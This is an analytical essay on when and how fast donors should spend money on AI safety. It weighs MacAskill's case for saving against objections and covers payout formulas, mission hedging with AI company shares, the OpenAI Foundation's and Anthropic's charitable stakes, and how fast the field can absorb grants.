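Manifund's main objection is that other donors' money will grow as well. Many likely funders of this work have their wealth in Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies, and have promised to give it away but can't sell yet. Manifund imagines a donor who could give $1 billion this year and account for half of all funding. If the donor waits until the $1 billion has become $10 billion, the AI-rich donors' $100 billion a year will have become $1 trillion a year, and the donor will account for 1%.

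The donor's share falls from 50% to 1% because new donors arrive. The tenfold return doesn't change that share, since $1 billion is 1% of $100 billion and $10 billion is 1% of $1 trillion. Manifund similarly granted, in reply to a reader, that AI investments might do very well, but expected total giving to grow much more.

Manifund assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to its share of the funding. For a small donor, this is the same as assuming η = 1, where doubling everyone's spending halves the good that the next dollar does. The table shows how much good a saved dollar does later, compared with spending it now, if the value of extra spending falls more slowly than that. In each case, the dollar grows tenfold while the field's funding grows from $2 billion to $1 trillion a year.

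| How fast extra spending loses value | Research costs the same as now | Research becomes 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| η = 0.5 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| η = 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| η = 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When η = 1, MacAskill's bargains don't help, because cheap research lets all the other donors buy a hundred times as much as well. At 0.7, the value that Cook and Corlouer used for research, a saved dollar still does only half as much good as one spent now. Waiting is better only in the top right cell. But the result is very sensitive to how much other donors give. If the field's funding reaches $100 billion a year instead of $1 trillion, η is 0.7 and research becomes 100 times cheaper, the saved dollar does about 2.6 times as much good as one spent now. (MacAskill's bargain hunters would do better still if they moved before the other donors noticed the lower prices.)

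Nobody knows how much will come or when. *We need unhobbled donors*, an essay from May 2026 by someone who works on AI safety policy and communications, expects a large wave of money that arrives slowly and unevenly. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion, roughly a tenth of its value, but without a time frame. Anthropic had not announced a stock market listing at the time, and employees would have to wait months after one before selling. (By August the company was preparing for a listing.)

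The essay concludes that existing donors should give before large new funders arrive. The new funders won't know how to start organizations, so at first they will choose among those that already exist. A donor who pays for ten risky projects in 2026 therefore helps decide which ones get $50 million later. Its suggestions for making money available sooner include loans against future gifts, and swaps in which one donor funds AI safety now and another promises to fund the first donor's favorite cause later.

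Slow giving by donors made rich by AI could also be a reason to save, though. If they are still giving cautiously when the intelligence explosion begins, they will crowd out less of what other donors do. Some of their money also can't replace an independent donor's. METR, for example, can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation because it needs to stay independent of the companies whose models it evaluates. In 2030, a donor without ties to AI companies might still be one of the few able to fund such a group, however much total funding there is.

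### Control, and the time organizations need

Manifund also objects that MacAskill's plan relies on a world in which humans have already lost their influence. It argues that donors who wait until AI is even better, then hand it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment, are more or less letting AI take over. Manifund would rather spend while people still have some power, and use today's AI systems, which can already do many tasks.

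This objection is strongest for money meant for alignment. If AI systems are reliable enough to run a foundation, much of the alignment problem has already been solved without the donor, and if they aren't, giving them the money is dangerous. There may be a stage in between, when AI systems do useful research but people still check their work. MacAskill's plan works only if that stage lasts long enough for donors to spend a great deal of money. The objection is weaker for biodefense, because a donor can test a better air filter without trusting the AI system that designed it.

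Manifund also argues that new organizations need time to work out what to do, find people who want what they produce, build trust among their staff and earn legitimacy outside. Donors need practice too, and the more they give now, the more past grants they can learn from. Manifund doubts that donors can go quickly from giving away small amounts to giving away huge ones. MacAskill has a similar worry and agrees that spending now to prepare for later is often best, but Manifund thinks ordinary good grants mostly do this anyway. If Manifund is right, many more of today's grants count as preparation than MacAskill's 5% allows for.

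More money can't speed up some preparations. In the discussion of Manifund's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Denkenberger mentioned growing crops in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. He wanted this done long before AGI because he expects the risk of nuclear war and pandemics to be much higher around then.

Manifund also thinks donors could easily spend more than hundreds of millions a year. It pointed to the $20 billion it expected people to spend on the 2026 American elections, and offhandedly suggested giving $100 million to its own regranting program or buying Hampshire College. These are weak examples. The election total doesn't show what an extra dollar would achieve, and American charities, including foundations, can't legally support candidates. Manifund also has an obvious interest in its own program. It may still be right that the field could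 use more money, but that depends on how fast groups can hire and grow, and the essay gives little evidence about this.

### Already dead, already lost, or already winning

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, called MacAskill's position "bonkers". He argues in *AI #181* (2026) that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as quickly as possible to make it go well. He thinks that by the time MacAskill's donor is ready, either everyone will be dead, humanity will have lost in some other way, or things will be going well, with abundant funding and the moments of greatest influence already past. He also objects that investing in AI companies may speed up the danger. He accepts that a donor can hedge across different futures.

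Mowshowitz's argument leaves out a transition in which the outcome is still open. He could reply that other donors will have plenty of money then too, which is Manifund's point about crowding. But he also says that the best chances to influence events will be gone by then. This is his main disagreement with MacAskill, who expects many of the important decisions to come during the explosion. Mowshowitz thinks the most important decisions are those that determine whether people survive it.

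Carol N (2026), who posted Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* on the forum, offered an explanation for MacAskill's position. MacAskill thinks some futures in which humanity survives are far better than others, so aiming for the best of them is worth more than preventing extinction. Someone who believes this worries relatively less about catastrophe, and may see more clearly how to influence the outcome once the intelligence explosion has begun.

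In January, MacAskill estimated that a future without AI takeover would be only about 4% to 7% as valuable as the best possible one. If the figure is 5% and humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding takeover, removing the risk entirely would make the future a quarter better in expectation, while raising the 5% to 10% would make it twice as good.

Those numbers are a reason to work on how good the future will be, but they aren't enough to justify waiting. Waiting makes sense if the decisions that separate a good future from a mediocre one come late. OscarD, for instance, thinks the first missions to other galaxies could permanently set a civilization's values and institutions, and expects such missions to become possible soon. But if a few companies and governments settle who controls advanced AI before the explosion, money that arrives during it may come too late to affect either the risk or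 the quality of what follows. Denkenberger also observed that MacAskill hardly talked about risk in the podcast, and people who plan to put off most spending should state how much extra risk they accept.

### How much the premise changes the payout

A small chance that money stays useful can greatly change the best payout. Suppose a year of spending after transformative AI arrives counts for a share φ (phi) of a year of spending before it, and η = 1, so the benefit of a year's spending is its logarithm. A 1% larger fund can then spend 1% more every year, which raises each year's benefit by the same small amount. The value to the funder of an extra 1% of capital therefore depends on A, the total weight of the years in which spending counts.

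As before, a year t from now that comes before arrival has the weight e^(−(ρ + λ)t). Over all years these weights add up to 1/(ρ + λ). A year after arrival has the weight φe^(−ρt) times the chance that AI has already come, 1 − e^(−λt), and these add up to φλ/(ρ(ρ + λ)). Together they make

A = (1 + λφ/ρ)/(ρ + λ)

The last dollar spent today does 1/x of good, and a dollar kept does A/K. In the best plan the two are equal, so the payout is 1/A:

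x/K = (ρ + λ)/(1 + λφ/ρ)

The table uses a discount rate of 1% and a hazard rate of 15%. It only illustrates how much the premise matters, because nobody has a good way to measure φ.

| What spending after arrival counts for (φ) | Payout |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16% |
| 0.01 | 13.9% |
| 0.05 | 9.1% |
| 0.1 | 6.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 1% |

The formula gives 16% at φ = 0, as before, and 1% at φ = 1, where the arrival of AI doesn't matter and the funder pays out at its discount rate. The payout falls quickly between these two values because a funder with a 1% discount rate cares about a very long future. The years before arrival have a total weight of about 6, while the years after it would have a weight of about 94 if spending still counted in full.

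φ is an average over everything that could happen after arrival. (A false alarm isn't part of it, because AI hasn't arrived in that case.) If a funder gives a one-in-five chance to a future in which spending counts half as much as now, and expects money to be useless otherwise, φ is 0.1. That funder is 80% sure that the deadline is real, but should still pay out only 6.4% a year instead of 16%.

The assumption that money keeps its remaining use forever is the weak point, since MacAskill's argument is about a limited period. If spending matters for only five years after transformative AI arrives, and each of those years matters as much as a year before arrival, the payout is about 9%. It falls to about 2% if each matters ten times as much.

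Manifund recommends spending 30% to 50% by the end of 2029, or roughly 9% to 15% a year. With a five-year window, that rate fits a funder who thinks a year of the transition matters anywhere from a tenth as much as a year now to slightly more. The 5% in MacAskill's draft, about 1.5% a year, requires each of those years to matter 13 or 14 times as much as a year now. That is a strong claim, though not an absurd one if a few years really do contain a century of progress, and it has to hold after allowing for all the other donors spending at the same time.

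When η = 1, the return on investments does not affect the payout rate, as in the earlier formulas, so even a hundredfold return gives a funder acting alone no reason to pay out less. Very high returns justify a lower payout only if η is below 1.

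## Charitable endowments held in AI company shares

Much of the money that could pay for AI safety work over the next few years is still held as shares in AI companies. The owners have to decide when to sell as well as when to give. One reason to keep the shares is mission hedging, which means holding investments that gain value if the problem the donor wants to solve gets worse. If AI advances quickly, a donor who owns AI shares gets richer just as the need for safety work grows.

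Suppose a donor has $100 million and thinks AI is equally likely to advance fast or slowly over the next four years. AI shares double in the fast case and halve in the slow one, while a broad index fund gains 25% in both. Either investment is worth $125 million on average, so an ordinary investor would choose the less risky index fund. But suppose also that $1 million of safety spending does three units of good in the fast case and one in the slow case.

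| Investment | Good done if AI is fast | Good done if AI is slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | $200 million × 3 = 600 | $50 million × 1 = 50 | 325 |
| Index fund | $125 million × 3 = 375 | $125 million × 1 = 125 | 250 |

The donor does 30% more good with the AI shares, although they earn no more on average, because they provide the most money when each dollar is most useful. This argument doesn't rely on MacAskill's hope that AI investments will multiply 10 or 100 times, and it holds even if the market has priced AI shares correctly. But it depends on money being more useful in the fast case. The two investments would do equal good if a dollar were equally useful in both cases, and the index fund would do more good if nobody had time to use the money in the fast case.

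### When other donors hold the same shares

The example assumes that only one donor holds AI shares. If all the other AI safety donors hold them too, their budgets double in the fast case and halve in the slow one. When η = 1, $1 million then does 1.5 units of good in the fast case instead of 3, and 2 in the slow case instead of 1. The donor would do 200 units of good on average with AI shares and 219 with the index fund. AI shares are better only if η is below about 0.8. At Cook and Corlouer's value of 0.7, they do 4% more good than the index fund.

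The right amount of hedging therefore depends on what the rest of the field owns. Before Anthropic's listing in November 2026, some people who wanted donors to sell estimated that most of the field's wealth outside Dustin Moskovitz's fortune was in AI companies, and thought this was probably too much. A new donor whose wealth is in real estate might still have good reason to buy AI shares when an Anthropic employee has good reason to sell them.

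A single company's shares are also a poor hedge against AI progress in general. If a competitor built much better models, Anthropic's shares could collapse even while AI was advancing very fast. TNW argued more broadly in *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* that if AI valuations fall, the budget for checking AI systems shrinks just as the case for checking them gets stronger. Mission hedging assumes instead that falling valuations mean slower progress and less danger. Either could be true, depending on why the shares fall. Owning shares in several AI developers and chipmakers protects a donor against one company falling behind, but not against a serious accident that frightens investors away from all of them.

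Owning the shares also creates a conflict of interest. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of AI safety, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round. He has described his policy as roughly investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, and he accepts that it is fair to criticize him for it. He argues that prominent AI founders can raise money without him, that he gives more when he is richer, and that his giving is needed more if AI progresses faster. The last reason is mission hedging, though he didn't use the term. Another person in the same discussion had declined to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favor.

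Buying listed shares from another investor gives the company little or no new capital, which removes part of the problem. But an endowment that owns the shares still gains when the company grows, and might be slow to fund a campaign for a law that would hurt the company's profits.

### Cash that arrives too late

When a reader asked Tallinn whether he could take profits out of Anthropic in time, he called illiquidity "a big constraint to my philanthropy". He added that in very short timelines, his policy of investing in startups and giving away the proceeds "does not work too well". His grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund had grown from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. He said the limits on these grants included illiquidity and cryptocurrency prices, and that the figures left out about half of his giving.

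Suppose that in the fast case of the two-case example, the donor might not be able to turn the AI shares into useful spending before transformative AI arrives, and that the money is worthless afterward. If the chance of this is above one in four, the donor does better with the index fund. Restrictions on selling and the time charities need to hire staff both raise that chance.

Advocates of selling urged shareholders who planned to give to AI safety to sell and donate most of that money right away. They argued that AI shares would return the most if timelines were short, which is also when donors would most regret having waited. They also expected a great deal of new AI safety money within one or two years, anticipating the crowding that Manifund later described. They warned against donor-advised funds because money in them can only go to charities, which can do only limited lobbying.

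One critic replied that donors would be wiser in a year, and illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose a donor values $1 for a favorite project today as much as $1.70 for the same project next year. By then the donor may have found a much better project, so $1.40 of uncommitted money next year might be as good as the dollar today. The donor should therefore wait if the expected return is above 40%. Without the chance to learn, the return would have to be above 70%. Another critic doubted that cash was the bottleneck, since the largest AI safety funder could already have given away far more than it did.

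Shareholders can sell without donating the proceeds right away. Those who want to keep the hedge but need access to cash can sell private shares and buy listed AI shares, which they can turn back into cash in a day or so. One participant calculated that an investment in Nvidia shares, half of it made with borrowed money, had grown about fortyfold since January 2021, but admitted to choosing a winner in hindsight. A donor who borrows to invest can also lose everything in a crash. It seems reasonable to hold cash for the grants planned over the next year or two and take risks only with the rest. Many of the largest holders aren't yet free to sell.

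### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (Beaty, 2026), an agreement with regulators in October 2025 left the Foundation's board in charge of the business and settled the size of the Foundation's stake, which OpenAI valued at $130 billion. Reports put the stake at 26% or 27%, so each percentage point is worth about $5 billion at that valuation, five times what the Foundation plans to give away in a year.

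The paper value has since risen. David Manheim's *$1 billion is not enough* (2026) estimated that it was well over $150 billion by March 2026. In May, *We need unhobbled donors* described $25 billion as roughly a tenth of the total, which implies about $250 billion.

The Foundation committed that $25 billion in October 2025, without a time frame. In March it pledged to grant at least $1 billion over the following year. Its giving had been much smaller. In 2024 the nonprofit granted $7.6 million, and in December 2025 it announced $40.5 million for community groups working on AI literacy, civic life and economic opportunity. The table compares these amounts with the three estimates of its wealth.

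| | Stake worth $130 billion | $150 billion | $250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40.5 million in grants announced in December 2025 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| $1 billion planned for a year | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| $25 billion total commitment | 19% | 17% | 10% |
| What a 5% payout would come to | $6.5 billion | $7.5 billion | $12.5 billion |

At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to fulfill its commitment. If the estimates for October and May are both right, its wealth grew by about $120 billion in between, so the planned spending hardly slows its growth.

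The money is for life sciences and health research, and for reducing AI's harm to jobs, the economy and mental health. The part closest to AI safety is a program on "AI resilience" led by Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder. In Beaty's account, neither announcement included a set amount for AI safety.

### The case for spending tens of billions a year

Manheim argues that the Foundation should spend tens of billions of dollars each year whatever it expects to happen to AI. If OpenAI keeps growing through steady improvements, the stake will grow much faster than 5% a year, and the Foundation can afford to give away much of the gain. If OpenAI builds AI that transforms the world, the Foundation will be even richer, but a prosperous world will have less use for its grants. He thinks OpenAI's expectation of AGI within five years justifies planning to spend everything within a decade. If AI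 shares are in a bubble, the Foundation should sell at today's high prices.

The second case fits his figure well. $150 billion earning 5% a year would fund about $19 billion a year of spending for ten years, by the formula for a fixed closing date. The bubble case is a reason to sell, but not in itself a reason to spend, because the Foundation could put the proceeds into government bonds. He also compares the plan with the 5% the Foundation would have to pay out if its holding were technically an endowment, but the legal minimum depends on whether an organization is a private foundation.

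He says special shares would let the Foundation keep appointing OpenAI's directors after it sold much of its stake. He also argues that if large sales made the price collapse, that would show the business had never justified its valuation. This is too simple, since heavy selling can push down the price of a sound company for a while. But investors can absorb a lot of AI stock when demand is strong. In November, Anthropic and its early investors sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of $93.5 billion (Anthropic 2026).

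Michael Townsend replied that if OpenAI's value does become astronomical, the Foundation would do much better to wait than to sell early. He suggested that many grantees would rather have $10,000 in six years than $100 today. In that case, the Foundation's shares would amount to an endowment for humanity.

Manheim answered that if the stake grows a hundredfold in six years, giving away $20 billion a year would cost only about 13% of the eventual total. But that figure covers only the first year's $20 billion. Six yearly payments, starting immediately, would cost about a quarter of the eventual $15 trillion, so the Foundation would give away $120 billion early and end up with $3.7 trillion less. Townsend is right that this is a poor exchange in dollar terms. But Manheim also points out that a foundation that struggles to spend 13% of $150 billion well would find it much harder to spend a large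 share of $15 trillion. If so, the last few trillion may be worth very little, and giving the $120 billion early could be the better use of the money.

Tobias Häberli objected that a new foundation can't direct so much money well in its first years. He pointed to Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna fund. It directed about $4 billion between 2014 and mid-2025 and didn't exceed $1 billion in a year until 2025. He wanted the OpenAI Foundation to commit publicly to raising its giving quickly, perhaps to 5% of its assets by 2028. Even that would mean nearly tripling its giving two years in a row if its stake stayed at $150 billion, and more if the stake grew.

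Manheim thought that target was far too cautious for an organization whose leaders expect AGI so soon. He said the Foundation could give through established grantmakers and charities, such as GiveWell and GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, while it built up its own staff. If it paid out the $25 billion within two years, he would accept that it was doing its job. Häberli agreed with several of these points but asked whether the rest of the board shared Sam Altman's short timelines, which nobody in the discussion could establish.

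The suggestion about established charities weakens Häberli's objection, since those charities can take large sums without waiting for a new foundation to hire. But the suggestion mostly concerns global poverty and health. Manheim thinks OpenAI itself should pay for alignment work, so even if he is right, the Foundation could spend tens of billions a year and give hardly any of it to independent AI safety groups.

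### Anthropic's charitable shares

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to $87.64 by the close on November 23 (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Three groups of shares, together roughly 20% of the company, are meant for charitable or public purposes (Sultan and Shah, *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*).

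Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total, into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. They were worth $74 billion at the November 23 price. The Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic explained that it chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people. It ruled out using the Fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. Like the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the Fund has no minimum payout, and its money stays under its owner's control.

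Whoever controls Anthropic therefore also controls the Fund. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the directors. The Fund's shares carry no votes, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic had not yet published detailed rules on who would choose the Fund's recipients.

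Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the Fund's stake for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline, reportedly the $83 listing price. At $124.50 a share, the Fund could own 7% of the company, and its stake would grow from $70 billion to about $148 billion. This strengthens the mission hedge because the Fund would gain more than an ordinary shareholder if Anthropic did very well, but the hedge still depends on one company.

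The founders' pledges are larger but less certain. Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its October estimate on the latest private share price. The founders' holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* total 1.70 billion shares, and 80% of those were worth $113 billion at the listing price, close to the $112 billion that the Associated Press reported. The pledges gained more than $30 billion on paper in under a month. Anthropic's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the amounts, dates or recipients.

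About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its equity donation program. The company matches longer-serving employees' pledges three to one and newer employees' pledges one to one. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged $23 billion and the match would add $53 billion. If both figures are right, about two-thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the higher match. According to Mowshowitz, employees also get votes on certain special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they pledge, which may give some a second reason to take part.

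### From pledged shares to money in a charity's account

Few of these shares can fund grants immediately. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, they must set the number of shares, price and date in advance, and many will then wait 60 days before the sale. Many employees can't sell or even give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to an Associated Press report on KSL. The general restriction lasts up to 180 days, until mid-May. For the founders it lasts up to a year, until November 18, 2027, although they may be able to sell some shares earlier.

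The table shows how far the money had got by late November 2026, with all shares valued at $87.64.

| Stage | Amount | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | About $119 billion | The founders decide whether, when and to whom to give |
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic chooses recipients and pays them |
| Employees' pledged shares | About $21 billion | Restrictions end and employees make the gifts |
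| Anthropic's match | About $49 billion | Anthropic adds shares to the employees' gifts |
| Donor-advised funds | No total published | Donors recommend grants |
| Working charities | $500,000 in named first grants | Nothing |

The $500,000 was the first part of a separate $50 million that Anthropic pledged to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation for local nonprofits through 2027. It went to groups including a food bank and a winter shelter. The figure leaves out other company programs and employees' private giving, and nobody could expect much more within days of a listing. But it shows why a nonprofit can't use a headline about $156 billion for charity, TechCrunch's estimate at $95 a share, to predict what it will receive. By November 23 the same shares were worth $12 billion less.

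Anthropic has announced no payout timetable for the Fund, and its founders have announced none for their pledges. In a widely quoted projection, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated new giving at about $37 billion a year, assuming that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold $370 billion and pay out 10% annually. She thought the figure could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and payout rates rose. At the OpenAI Foundation's planned rate of about 0.7%, the same $370 billion would produce about $2.6 billion a year.

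People who study or serve wealthy donors disagree about which is more likely. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, a donor-advised fund provider that works with Anthropic, told the Associated Press that people in AI were already giving. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, also expected AI's dangers and promise to make these donors act more urgently, but said few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe".

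It is even less clear how much of the money is for AI safety. Anthropic gave AI's effect on workers as its example for the Public Benefit Fund, and said its safety research takes place inside the company. The US Treasury secretary said one founder planned to donate to the Trump Accounts children's savings program. Employees may just as easily donate to global health or animal welfare. If AI safety received 5% of Ransohoff's $37 billion, that would be about $1.9 billion a year, several times what donors were spending on it before the listing. The 5% is only an illustration, and neither company has published a target.

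Timing limits the founders' gifts more than those of employees, who could give sooner. If a founder sells shares in November 2027 and immediately funds a new research group that needs two years to produce something useful, the results will arrive in late 2029. According to the Metaculus forecast, general AI has more than a one-in-four chance of arriving before then.

### How a nonprofit should plan for expected gifts

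A nonprofit should estimate the date and probability of an expected gift from an AI company shareholder, but leave the gift out of its reserve until the money arrives. Suppose a safety group spends $4 million a year and has $3 million in the bank at the start of December 2026. An Anthropic employee hopes to give it $2 million in 2027, and the director thinks there is a 40% chance of this. The gift is worth $800,000 on average, but the group will receive either $2 million or, more probably, nothing.

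The group's runway is still nine months, to the end of August. If the employee is free to sell in mid-May and then must wait 60 days, the cash could be available in mid-July. That would leave about six weeks for the gift to reach the group through a donor-advised fund. Even if the employee kept every promise, a modest delay could leave the group unable to pay its staff.

Having several such donors is less secure than it seems. If five people each independently have a 40% chance of giving $400,000, the chance that none gives is only 8%. If they all work for the same company and will give only if its share price holds up, that chance could be close to 60%. The director should therefore treat them as closer to one donor than to five, and look for income that doesn't depend on AI shares. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists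 had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

The group can still prepare. GiveDirectly spent months finding out what would stop it from growing quickly. According to KSL, it had secured investment to supply many more phones, which recipients need to receive its payments. A safety group could plan which posts it would fill first, talk to possible supervisors, and ask each donor whether their promise is binding and whether it is for a fixed sum or a number of shares. The group would lose little by taking these steps if the gift never came. But it should wait to hire ten people or sign a five-year lease until it has the cash or a binding promise from someone who can already pay.

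## How fast the field can spend money well

Absorptive capacity is how much money a field can use in a year before extra money achieves markedly less. The payout formulas represent it crudely through η, which sets how quickly the value of extra spending falls. But a real field's capacity changes from year to year, partly because of what donors funded earlier.

AI safety research needs skilled researchers, managers and founders to start new groups. Donors need evaluators who can tell good proposals from bad ones. Many experiments also need compute, the processing power that AI models run on. A group with a good experiment in mind can often rent more compute within weeks, but developing a research leader takes years, and a new think tank may need just as long to earn legislators' trust.

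### Limits that earlier spending would have relaxed

Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers in 2026. Each can train two newcomers at a time, and after two years half of the newcomers can train others. If donors pay for every training place from the start, the field has 200 senior researchers in 2028 and 400 in 2030, who can then train 800 newcomers. If nobody pays for training until 2030, the field still has 100 senior researchers, and a donor who arrives that year with ten times the money can fund only 200 places.

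The field can't take more than 200 trainees in 2026. Whether donors should fill every place now or hold their money until the field is bigger depends on how capacity grows. If it grows only when someone pays to use it, donors should fill every place now. The case for waiting is stronger if capacity grows anyway, either because universities and AI companies train people at their own expense or because AI systems learn to do the work.

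The history of Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, mostly supports the second donor's position. Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that when Coefficient Giving began funding the field in 2015, it lacked talented people to fund and a clear idea of what they should do. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training program for AI safety researchers. The first MATS cohort had five fellows. The program now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows, accepts 4% to 7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger picked this example because it succeeded, and some of those alumni would have entered the field without MATS. Still, many of the researchers whom donors can fund today came through programs that someone funded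 years ago.

A shortage of grantmakers can hide how much money a field could use. Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), wrote before the recent expansion that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its giving. He added that when his team looked for projects it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to start. That is some evidence against the idea that good projects were going unfunded everywhere. But a project is ready to start only once it has a team and a plan, and people are less likely to form a team if they doubt that anyone will fund it.

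The supply of projects has since grown. Zvi Mowshowitz has evaluated applications several times for Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, he wrote that he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, found an abundance in 2024, and saw even more good ones in 2025, many from groups outgrowing what the fund could support. This is one person's impression, and he didn't have time to investigate all the applications seriously.

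In China, money seems to be the tighter limit. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* describes ambitious people in Beijing who would gladly have worked on AI safety full-time but had hardly any funded positions to apply for. The country has hundreds of billionaires, but its rules on philanthropy make it hard to pay independent groups, and more money in San Francisco doesn't fix this shortage.

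### Coefficient Giving's acceleration

In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building. It committed $351 million in 2025 and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
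|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | Roughly $0.7 billion | Over $1 billion | About $2 billion expected |
| One-off allocation to GiveWell's charities | None | None | About $1 billion |
| AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Technical AI safety team alone | $46 million | $157 million | No figure published |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by early autumn |

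The 2024 total is inferred from Berger's statement that giving rose by over 50% in 2025. He gave the $2 billion figure for 2026 to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. About half of that goes to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends, and TNW noted that Coefficient Giving described this money as a one-off surge. The doubling of Coefficient Giving's total therefore doesn't show that AI safety can absorb twice as much, and evidence for that would have to come from the AI figures alone.

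The 2026 figures don't quite add up. A billion dollars for GiveWell's charities, over a billion for AI and more than $150 million for biosecurity already exceed $2 billion, before any money for farm animals or other causes. The AI figure most likely counts commitments that grantees will spend over several years. Redwood Research, a technical safety group, is to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, is to get $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year. The $68 million is more than double what Epoch received from Coefficient Giving in the previous four years combined, so its yearly support will at least roughly triple. The field's actual spending in 2026 will be well below the headline figure.

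Coefficient Giving said it is in a hurry because its staff think transformative AI may arrive sooner than they used to, possibly within a few years, and because they expect a wave of new donors and want larger organizations to be ready for them. The earlier argument about trainees also applies to whole organizations. Coefficient Giving wrote that organizations need calendar time to hire and plan, so money received today is worth more than money arriving in two years.

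To move faster, Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations and let people closer to each grant decide. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, got an initial $10 million for an institute that will bring mathematicians into AI safety. In the spring, people in the field were still complaining that good projects often waited three to six months for a decision.

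The grants are also much larger. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The largest for AI safety is $160 million to Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving and meant to expand rigorous alignment research. If a researcher with support staff and compute costs $1 million a year, which is only a round guess, the grant pays for 160 researcher-years, or 32 researchers for five years. It is also more than four times the funding of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which had £27 million from governments, companies and charities combined for about 60 projects, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

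One large grant takes much less of a funder's time than 60 small ones, but it puts a lot of money behind one group's judgment. That group must also do the hiring and supervising that the funder would otherwise spread across many teams. Nobody can yet tell how well Resolution will do this.

In his March letter, six months before the post on urgent scaling, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because grantmakers had limited time and new organizations initially take more work per dollar than existing ones. By the end of August, AI giving was on course to nearly triple. Coefficient Giving still names staff time as its main constraint, but that constraint loosened within months once the organization changed its procedures and hired more staff.

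### Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's horizon

Most of this money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In *Our Story*, they recall that they wanted to give away the vast majority of their wealth when they founded Good Ventures in 2011. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) reports that they now aim to do so as quickly as they can. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna said they were starting to "approach a spend-down rate", but she gave no date for finishing. The only time limit on record seems to be in Wikipedia's *Good Ventures*, which says the foundation aims to spend most or all of its money before Tuna and Moskovitz die. Both were around 40 in late 2025, so that could mean four decades or more.

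Forbes India's *Change agents* put Dustin Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion in late 2025. It put the assets of Good Ventures, the foundation he started with his wife, Cari Tuna, at about $10 billion, with more in donor-advised funds. At a 5% real return, $21 billion can sustain $1.05 billion of giving a year. The couple gave over $600 million in fiscal 2025, about 3% of that total, and their fortune kept growing.

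If they supply $1.8 billion of Coefficient Giving's $2 billion in 2026 and repeat that every year, the $21 billion will last about 17 years. Without the one-off billion for GiveWell's charities, they would give $800 million a year, which is less than the investment return, so the fortune would grow. Spending it all in ten years would take about $2.7 billion a year. If transformative AI arrives by 2030, even the 17-year pace would leave most of the fortune unspent.

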